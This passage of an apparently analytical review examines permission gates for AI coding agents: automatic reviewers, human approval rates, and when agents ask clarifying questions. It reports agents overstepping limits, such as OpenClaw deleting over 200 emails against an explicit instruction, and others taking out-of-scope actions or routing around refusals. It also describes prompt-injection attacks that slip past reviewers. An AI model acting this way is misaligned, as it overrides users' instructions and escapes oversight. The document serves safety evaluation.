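Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review stopped 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and 99.3% of artificial prompt injections. The first figure is higher than the 83% implied by Anthropic's test, but the companies used different cases, and Anthropic's were real. The 99.3% fell to 90.2% when OpenAI counted more categories of prompt injection, such as destructive deletion. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the extra misses weren't serious.

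### Evidence from real sessions and outside testers

When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it argued that the reviewer was at least as safe as an ordinary user answering prompts. It cited an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which auto mode blocked many more dangerous commands than people did. It also cited evidence from real sessions and outside tests.

The real sessions were from May and June 2026. Anthropic used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Deleting rows from a live database, for example, scored 7 for severity. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode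 sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in either mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 15 of which caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 238 manual sessions and 625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. The bias could also run the other way and hide some of auto mode's advantage. We can't tell which way it runs without knowing the number of sessions in each mode and the share flagged.

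Users also chose their own mode at that time. Anthropic's documentation recommends Manual mode for sensitive work, so manual sessions may have had access to more live databases. The comparison is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that auto mode prevented the harm.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the reviewer, mostly by giving it more information about the user's environment. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

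That 7% includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. If the reviewer originally missed 12% of the unseen attacks too, it would still miss nearly 8% of them after the changes, so the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. Apollo chose attacks to find the reviewer's weak points, so neither the 12% nor the 7% estimates how often the reviewer fails in ordinary use.

Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the reviewer, because the newest Claude models resisted nearly every attack without one. In bypassPermissions mode, which has no reviewer, an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded. The safeguards made a clearer difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was easier to mislead. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the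 time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

Zero successful attacks in 720 runs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the runs covered only 72 scenarios, and ten runs of one scenario aren't ten independent tests. The attack success rate across similar scenarios could still be as high as about 4%. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* says that in late August an outside researcher reported successful attacks on auto mode in a few runs outside the tested set.

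### When the instructions are vague

Automatic reviewers have done worst on AmPermBench, a set of 128 maintenance requests with clear goals but unclear limits. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to test auto mode on jobs such as cancelling computing tasks and deleting old files. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

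Part of the problem was that 36.8% of the 253 actions were edits inside the project, which skip review. This mattered most in the file-deletion tasks, where the usual command was sometimes unavailable and the agents edited the project's records directly. Auto mode missed 92.9% of the out-of-scope actions in those tasks. Anthropic's argument that version control makes edits safe is reasonable for source code but weaker for a file that another program acts on, because the damage may be done before anyone looks at the change.

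The reviewer also did badly on the 160 actions it did see. It missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones, which means it blocked about 30% of them, compared with 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Its decisions on these tasks were therefore no better than chance. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the test in November with newer software and found out why the reviewers did so badly. On the original requests, the reviewer in Claude Code approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, the one in Codex 93%, and the one in Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent, 80%. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a limit that didn't appear in the request or in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user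 asked the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention that limit.

The researchers then added a sentence to each request that stated its limits, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| | Out-of-scope actions approved | With limits stated | Acceptable actions blocked | With limits stated |
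|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The first column differs from the earlier percentages because the reviewers didn't always repeat their decisions. The table is a poor guide to which product is safest because each reviewer judged its own agent's actions, and Claude Code's agent proposed only 24 out-of-scope actions, compared with 84 from Codex's. The researchers also made Codex ask for approval inside its sandbox, where it would normally act without review.

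Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't solve the problem. The reviewers in Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer whenever a decision reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the reviewers. In 384 new runs with the extra sentence, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action, so the reviewers had nothing to catch. This is the best case, though, because the researchers took the sentences from the answer key. Real users may forget a limit, or not realise that one is needed until they see what the agent is about to do. That is a reason to ask the person, who knows whose files they meant. Auto mode, however, encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions.

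The study also shows that reviewers miss more out-of-scope actions when they can't see the results of earlier commands. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier command. Yang and colleagues had nine models review the same actions under a common procedure. Even with the limits stated, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations when they couldn't see earlier outputs, and 4% when they could. Anthropic acknowledges this blind spot and accepts it in exchange for protection against prompt injection.

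Codex's remaining errors point to a problem with the idea of stopping only before risky actions. In one run with the limits stated, its reviewer identified 30 medium-risk actions as having little authorisation from the user, but still approved 16 of them. Its reasons for nearly all 16 included that the action was reversible, small or limited in scope. But a user may have ruled out an action even if it is easy to undo.

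### Judgement or guarantee

The software developer Simon Willison objects to relying on a model at all. When auto mode came out, he wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that he was unconvinced by AI-based protections against prompt injection because they are "non-deterministic by nature". He wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that predictably restricts file access and network connections. The AmPermBench results support his point about unpredictability. When Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's reviewer judge the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times, it missed 13, then 10, then 16.

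By August, Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constant prompts. But he pointed out that it had still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and he asked for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He preferred agents with no access to data or tools that could cause serious harm. He has since explored a design in which the agent runs outside the sandbox and the code it executes runs inside.

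A sandbox gives a firmer guarantee than a reviewer, but only about what it blocks. An agent updating a live website needs access to it, and a sandbox that allows this access will let through bad updates as well as good ones. Willison's argument is therefore a good reason to have a strict sandbox, but it doesn't remove the need to judge actions that must affect things outside it.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposals, looking for designs that work better than constant prompts or a model's judgement. They identified three aims: little effort for the user, rules written in a precise logical form, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model. Each proposal pursued at least one aim, but none achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

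They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, and found that most offered either frequent prompts or a reviewer over which the user had little control. With the Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting on, Claude created an email draft without asking and said it had inferred permission from the request. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser and opened Gmail freely. Codex let users turn Auto-review on or off, but only for all tools at once.

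The hidden approvals are the most serious of these findings, because a user who thinks every action needs approval may stop watching for mistakes. The criticism fits Claude Code less well. Michael and Roesner write that in auto mode a model decides on all actions, but the user's ask and deny rules take effect first, without any model. Those rules give the guarantee Willison wants, but only for actions the user anticipated.

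OpenAI writes that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and should be used alongside a good sandbox and monitoring. Trębacz and colleagues add that testers misled it into approving commands, and that it can't be relied on against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems, even though the company found its automated reviewer more reliable than people. This advice makes sense if someone who approves one release a week pays more attention than someone who answers a hundred prompts a day. Users can follow it without leaving auto mode by writing an ask rule for the commands that release software.

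## Letting the agent decide when to ask

Permission rules and automatic reviewers judge actions that an agent has already chosen. In the vague maintenance requests that Yang and colleagues studied, the problem started earlier, when the user left out a limit and the agent didn't notice. Some developers therefore want the agent itself to decide when to stop. It reads the files as it works, so it is often the first to encounter a choice that the instructions don't cover. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same with their models.

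### Asking what the user wants

Asking what the user wants is different from asking for permission. The agent building the like button needs information when it asks whether visitors without an account can like a post. When it asks whether it may change the live database, it has already chosen an action and needs approval.

An agent can badly need information even when nothing dangerous is at stake. Gulati and colleagues give the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a quarterly report before realising that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. Every action could be harmless and easy to undo, so a rule against risky actions would not stop the agent, and the report would still be useless. Only 0.8% of agents' actions on Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build on Claude, appeared to be irreversible, so an agent that stopped only before irreversible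 actions would rarely stop.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a chocolate lava cake. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's rules for its models, explains that the company counts both placing the order straight away and flatly refusing as mistakes. The model should ask whether the user is making a deliberate exception or would like to wait a little before deciding.

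### Turning doubt into a decision

An agent deciding whether to ask needs to estimate how likely its best guess is to be wrong. The simplest method is to have the model state its confidence. Another is to have it plan the task several times and see how often the plans disagree. If eight out of ten plans allow only members to like a post and two allow anyone to, the agent might estimate an 80% chance that the user wants to limit likes to members.

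Some doubts make no difference to the work, so an agent needs more than doubt to justify asking. The usual approach is to calculate the value of information, which is how much better the agent's decision would be if it knew the answer. Suppose a wrong guess about the like button would take 30 minutes to fix and a question takes two minutes of the user's time. If the agent has a 20% chance of being wrong, guessing wastes 6 minutes on average, so it should ask. If it is 97% sure, guessing wastes 0.9 minutes on average, so it should carry on. Asking and guessing break even when the chance of being wrong is about 7%. This is the one-stop rule with the agent's own estimate in place of *e*, and with *h* = 1 on the assumption that the user knows what they want.

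The calculation goes wrong when the agent is overconfident. If its stated confidence is 97% but it is right only 80% of the time, it will skip the question, and repairs will take an average of six minutes per decision when asking would have taken two. Developers can correct for this by comparing the model's stated confidence with how often it is right.

That correction doesn't help when the agent never considers the alternative. An agent that hasn't considered fiscal quarters will use calendar quarters in all ten of its plans, and their agreement will look like certainty. This is a serious problem for the view that the agent is best placed to judge where the instructions run out, because it can ask only about gaps it has detected, and the ones that lead to serious mistakes are often those it missed.

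### What Claude Code stops for

Anthropic's February 2026 study is the best evidence on how often an agent asks questions in ordinary use. In a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. Cosmic, a software company, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude Code asked a question in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

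The study also lists the most common reasons why Claude stopped:

| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To get missing passwords, tokens or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Choices of approach and vague requests together make up 48%, more than four times the share for approval. This is partly because Claude Code at the time asked for permission before most actions by default, so Claude rarely needed to ask for it separately.

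Anthropic takes the rise in questions on harder tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It also warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, may ask unnecessary questions, and may be responding to features such as plan mode. Complex tasks also contain more decisions. If a complex task has ten times as many as a simple one and Claude asks twice as often, it is asking about a much smaller share of them. To find out whether Claude asks about the right decisions, researchers would need to know what happened each time it could have asked and didn't.

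Claude's own questions may still matter most on hard tasks, because people check less there. On the public API, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

All of this predates auto mode, which discourages clarifying questions, so Claude may well ask less often now.

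### How long an answer stays useful

An agent can ask a good question too late for the answer to help. Gulati and colleagues supplied missing information partway through a task without letting the agents ask for it, so the experiment tested how much the information helped, not whether the agents would notice it was missing.

They expected the value to fall as the agent committed itself. If *C*(*t*) is the share of actions up to time *t* that depend on the missing information, then

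value at *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*(*t*)).

Taken literally, this makes an answer about the goal worthless after one step, since every step depends on the goal. It makes more sense if *C* is a share of the whole task. If a third of the task already depends on a guess, the answer can be worth at most two thirds of its initial value.

On this view, answers about goals and context (background knowledge of the field or company) should lose value fastest, because they shape everything that follows. Answers about inputs, such as which data to use, should lose value more slowly, since only some steps use the data and the agent can often find it on its own. The agent may break a constraint without knowing it, so a late answer about constraints may force it to undo work.

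The table gives the chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, for short tasks with online tools and for repairs to real software:

| Missing information | Task | Never supplied | Supplied after 10% | After 50% | After 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Tools | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% |
| Goal | Code repair | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% |
| Input | Tools | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% |
| Input | Code repair | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% |
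| Constraint | Tools | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% |
| Constraint | Code repair | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% |
| Context | Tools | 60% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Context | Code repair | 75% | 92% | 67% | 92% |

The steep fall for goals appears only in the tool tasks, which took between 6 and 20 actions. In code repair, an agent that learned the goal 90% of the way through did far better than one that never learned it. This contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer.

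The most likely explanation is that the formula assumes an agent can't undo its actions, while most edits to code are easy to undo. Another is that some of the repairs needed only one action when the instructions were complete, so all five timings fell on the same step, which reduces the differences between their results.

The results for constraints roughly matched the prediction in code repair, where the answer lost some of its value but never became harmful. The tool tasks can't be used to judge constraints, because agents succeeded only 12% of the time even with full instructions. I wouldn't draw conclusions from the context rows, which rest on 5 and 12 cases. In code repair, the agents did better without the context (75%) than with complete instructions from the start (67%), which can only be chance.

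Late answers also waste work. In a third set of tasks, in a simulated office, up to 21.7% of the agent's actions before the answer were useless when it came 90% of the way through, compared with none when it came 10% of the way through. How quickly answers lose value is uncertain, but these results give no reason to wait when the agent already knows it has a question about the goal.

### How often agents ask unprompted

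In a separate experiment, Gulati and colleagues let agents decide whether and when to ask. Three models each did 100 sessions of office tasks with missing information, and could ask a simulated user who knew the answer. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through, and Claude asked its first halfway through.

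The researchers call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, which seems harsh. Every task left out information it could have asked for, yet it did not ask in nearly half of the sessions. Some of the gaps were harmless, though, and an agent that recognised those would be right not to ask.

They also conclude that the models ask too late about goals, but that conclusion depends on results pooled from all three sets of tasks. In the office tasks alone, the timing of an answer about the goal made no measurable difference, because agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions.

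Asking more questions didn't lead to more success. GPT-5.2 completed 3% of its sessions and Claude completed 11%. The researchers suggest that the quality of the questions may matter more than the number, but they report that GPT-5.2's questions were more specific. Claude may simply have been better at office work. All three models are now old, and newer ones may ask questions differently.

The tasks came from LHAW, a 2026 benchmark of 285 incomplete requests. LHAW used a different procedure and also found that GPT-5.2 gained the least from each question, while Gemini models asked too little. Another benchmark, HiL-Bench, penalises agents both for asking too much and for failing to ask when they should. A sensible test has to penalise both, since an agent rewarded only for asking would learn to ask about everything.

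Several research groups now train models to decide whether to ask or go ahead, for example by simulating how the conversation would continue either way. According to Gulati and colleagues, these methods all adjust how unsure the model must be before it asks, and assume that an answer is equally useful at any point in the task. If answers about goals lose value quickly, the model should ask at a lower level of doubt at step 2 than at step 20.

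### What developers tell their models

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, requires the model and the user to agree on a clear "scope of autonomy". This scope covers which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as spending money), and when the model must pause.

A product can set the scope in advance, for example with an option to apply code edits automatically. Otherwise the model can propose one. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the model replies with a list of assumptions, including non-stop flights, a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline. It asks for corrections before it books anything. Checking several assumptions at once is far less annoying for the user than a separate question about each.

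Once a scope is confirmed, the model must keep to it even if going further seems to be in the user's interest. Every scope has a time limit, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. OpenAI also warns against scopes so narrow that users have to confirm trivial actions, because people may get used to confirming everything.

The current edition of the Model Spec, from 29 October 2026, leaves more to the model's judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand people's intentions well enough to handle situations that their instructions don't cover. According to 日本時事新聞, the model now needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that would burden the user much more than the request implies, or harm other people beyond what social norms allow. The section on side effects used to have the highest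 level of authority, so nobody could override it, but users now can. A new rule that users can't override requires the model to obey legitimate instructions to pause or stop.

The new edition also gives a reason to ask even when the model could probably guess the answer. The model should consider what the user might want on reflection, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as a decision the user has made. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new edition similar to the old one in practice and complains that many of its new examples are too easy to teach a model how to handle difficult cases. The lava cake example seems open to this criticism, because ordering and refusing are both plainly wrong, whereas an agent usually has to choose between asking a slightly annoying question and making a slightly risky guess.

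Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character than on rules. Anthropic asks Claude to raise doubts before starting a task rather than abandon it halfway, because a half-finished job can do more harm than finishing or never starting, just as a surgeon with doubts about an operation should decline it rather than stop in the middle.

Anthropic accepts that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks. It wants Claude to look for ways to avoid waiting, such as asking a question and continuing with other work, or making a choice that is easy to see and reverse. The best moment to pause is just before a potentially destructive action. In the one-stop rule, *q* is much smaller for an agent that keeps working while it waits, because the question then takes only the user's time to answer.

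### The deleted inbox

The main objection to this approach is that nothing forces the agent to follow an instruction to ask. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her main inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent deleted more than 200 emails.

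Screenshots that Willison reproduced show Yue asking the agent what it was doing while it kept running commands. One command, which the agent had labelled the "nuclear option", was to delete everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she had to run to the computer it was on. The case is now in a database of AI incidents, as the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

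Accounts of the cause differ. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the job filled the model's context, so OpenClaw compressed the conversation and lost the instruction. But Gizmodo reports that the agent later said it remembered the instruction and had violated it. This is weak evidence, because the agent could have seen the instruction again when Yue complained, or could have just been agreeing with her.

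Yue had tried the agent on a less important test inbox for weeks, and it had behaved well. If Windows Central is right, that trial may not have tested what later went wrong, because her real inbox was larger and the test inbox may never have filled the agent's context window.

Better judgement about when to ask wouldn't necessarily have saved the emails, since Yue's instruction was clear. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* uses the case to show that an instruction in ordinary language doesn't necessarily bind the agent, because it works only if the model still has it in context, understands it and follows it. A rule in the harness that requires approval for every deletion doesn't depend on the model's memory, and neither does read-only access to the email account.

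Training can make agents follow instructions more reliably. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer. It also built a monitor that watches the whole run for signs that the agent is bypassing a limit, and can pause the session and alert the user.

### Questions and gates together

People who want agents to ask more can accept this objection in full. Anthropic describes a model's ability to recognise its own uncertainty as a complement to permission systems and human oversight. Enforced gates, such as ask rules and sandboxes, suit actions that someone can name in advance, like deleting email. Nobody can write a rule against building the report on the wrong kind of quarter, so if anything catches that mistake early, it will probably be a question from the agent.

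The two can also help each other. A gate on purchases would stop the lava cake order and show the user the restaurant and the price. The user wants cake and would presumably click "allow". Only an agent that remembers the earlier request can point out that the user had asked for help resisting, which makes the stop far more useful.

People may relax the rules that require an agent to ask for approval because it already seems to ask sensibly. Someone whose agent has asked before every deletion for a month may see no reason to keep a rule requiring it. For irreversible actions, dropping the rule would be a mistake even with a very good agent, because the rule adds almost no burden while the agent is behaving well.

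## Do people catch mistakes when asked to approve?

Making an agent ask before it deletes a file protects the file only if the person reads the request and refuses when it is wrong. Those who favor frequent check-ins mostly assume that people will do this. Experiments in 2026 suggest that people approve many requests they should refuse, although the number depends on what the request shows them and probably on how many requests they have already answered.

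### One dangerous command among the safe ones

Anthropic cited the largest test when it made auto mode the default in August 2026. The company had hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

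They refused the dangerous command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

People in this test hardly ever noticed things the model reviewer missed, although the expectation that they will is one argument for keeping a person in the loop. They refused 5% of the 116 commands the reviewer allowed and 15% of those it blocked. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, about half a percentage point more than the reviewer stopped alone.

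People also got worse as a session went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with answering many permission prompts. But some of the fall could come from differences between people, because testers who approve everything without reading get through more prompts and so may be overrepresented among those who reached 50. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random.

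Anthropic makes the reviewer that won, and it published the result to explain why customers should stop approving actions by hand. The testers were also paid to work in a throwaway environment rather than on their own projects. A developer has more reason to stop a command that would delete her own database, so 13.6% is probably too low for real work. But the command was clearly dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated, both of which should have helped them.

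The announcement also gives no rate of wrongly refused commands for this test, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Indiscriminate blocking probably doesn't explain the reviewer's score, since auto mode blocked very few ordinary actions in Anthropic's earlier tests. I'd treat 13.6% as a rough estimate of how often inattentive people catch dangerous commands, not as the rate for developers in general. But developers at work would have to catch them six and a half times as often as these testers to match the reviewer.

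### Prompts and plans

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone can't establish that many of them approve without thinking, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused only those would approve 99.9%. Users refuse 3%, thirty times as many, so if that were the danger rate, they must often refuse for other reasons, such as the agent doing something they didn't want.

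When Claude presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time. They might read plans more carefully than approval prompts because a plan arrives before the work starts, when the request is fresh in their minds, and describes the job in ordinary language. There is also usually only one plan to read, while there might be dozens of prompts.

But a plan also gives people more to object to than a prompt does. Suppose a plan contains ten decisions, and each has a 5% chance of differing from what the person wanted. About 40% of such plans would contain at least one unwanted decision, so a person who read prompts and plans with equal care would still reject far more plans. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a change. The contrast is decent evidence that people engage with plans, but it doesn't show how often they catch bad ones. Measuring that would require planting errors in plans,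 as Anthropic did in prompts.

People may catch more mistakes when they can compare the work with what they wanted. In Zhou and colleagues' first study, people supervising small everyday tasks missed an error in only 5 of 40 trials. They were looking for mistakes and mostly judged finished results, so the comparison with Anthropic's testers is rough.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. Asked why they intervened, 65% said that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% that it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% said they intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Misunderstandings are presumably more common than dangerous commands, which would explain part of the difference. The answers still suggest that people supervise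 with the task in mind, and they often can't tell much about the task from a single command.

### When the agent argues for its choice

People can read a plan closely and still be persuaded by it. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports an October 2026 trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code to assess an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each analyst had to make four decisions about method, each between two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, gives the example of measuring crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. A coin flip that the analysts didn't know about determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it.

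Participants went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

This trial doesn't measure how often people catch mistakes, because neither option was a mistake. An analyst with no strong view might sensibly accept a good argument for a defensible method. The trial was also small, and according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

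This trial does bear on plan approval, and on questions where an agent offers a choice of approaches. If the agent recommends one option, the person's answer may mostly reflect the agent's preference. In the like button example, an agent that argues well for storing only the number of likes might win approval from a site owner who would have chosen differently without the argument. To learn what the owner prefers, an agent would do better to set out the options before recommending one, although the trial didn't test this.

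### What developers say they read

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers required an approval or a warning before risky actions, the most common safeguard. Yet 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

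Developers who reviewed code carefully weren't significantly more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest. Developers review code after it's written and can go back to it, but to approve an action they have to predict what it will do, usually in the middle of other work. However, developers who inspected diffs approved four of the seven types of action without close review less often.

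Hearing about a security or privacy incident involving agents didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of one, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to review approvals less closely, and they didn't make up for it with other safeguards.

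These are self-reported habits, not mistakes. It can be reasonable to approve a familiar, harmless command without checking it. The survey also had no question about which actions developers had allowed in advance, so two people who gave the same answer may have been seeing very different prompts.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

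About three quarters of respondents (76.6%) said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. If that is accurate, people should catch a dangerous deletion more often than their average attention suggests. But Anthropic's testers missed clearly dangerous commands most of the time. People may intend to look harder at such requests and still fail to notice when one arrives.

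Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference. Some tools use past decisions to predict what a person will allow. If someone has clicked "allow" forty times in a hurry, a tool that learns from those clicks will automatically allow similar actions, even though the person wasn't paying close attention when approving the earlier ones.

Even a correct refusal may not prevent harm. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. The one-stop rule counts a refused action as a loss avoided, which overstates the benefit of refusing if the agent can reach the same result another way.

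### Approving everyday actions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study by Ting Yan, tested 113 people without software backgrounds. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, an airport trip and follow-up tasks. The tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the person had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

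One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an automatic reviewer, which let some actions through and left the rest for the person to decide. Members of the third group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Automatic reviewer | Own rules |
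|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

Per-action approval did best here. It beat people's own rules by 20 percentage points after adjustment, and that difference remained statistically significant when Yan corrected for testing several comparisons. It beat the automatic reviewer by less than 6 points, or about 0.4 of an action per person, and Yan reports no test of that difference.

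The middle column is also weak evidence of how well the automatic reviewer works. The reviewer sent all seven overreach actions to the person, so a person approved every one that got through. If the reviewer had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all seven, along with three actions that the tasks required. So this study doesn't contradict Anthropic's, even though the automatic reviewer's group did slightly worse than the people who approved everything by hand.

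Rules did badly because people mostly put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were prompted about those actions later, and they approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups. Some of that gap arose because cautious people's "never" rules blocked actions they would have refused anyway, so they never saw prompts for them. But even counting the blocked actions, 60% of the overreach in this group went ahead.

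Yan's data can't show why, but perhaps people felt safer once they had written rules and so read the prompts less critically. What they said before the task was a poor predictor of what they approved. In 56 cases, someone had said beforehand that the assistant should never take an action, but had written a rule that made it ask for approval instead. They approved the action in 24 of those cases. All three groups felt about equally in control.

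An action counted as overreach isn't necessarily dangerous. In the group that approved everything by hand, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many would consider helpful. Without that action, the share of overreach the group approved drops from 40% to 32%. The day was also simulated, so nobody could lose money or files.

These people still caught far more than Anthropic's testers did. They answered at most 18 prompts, written in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of place. The testers had to catch one bad command in a session that could run past 50 prompts. People may well catch more when sessions are short and problems are common, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to tell.

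### Prompts that show the consequences

People may miss a mistake because the approval prompt leaves out what they need to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's limit.

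Each of 80 volunteers made 12 such decisions, half of them about unsafe actions, using one of four displays. The first was a conventional prompt with a short description. The second added the exact details of the action. The third added the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but put the consequence in one statement with links to the evidence, such as that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows.

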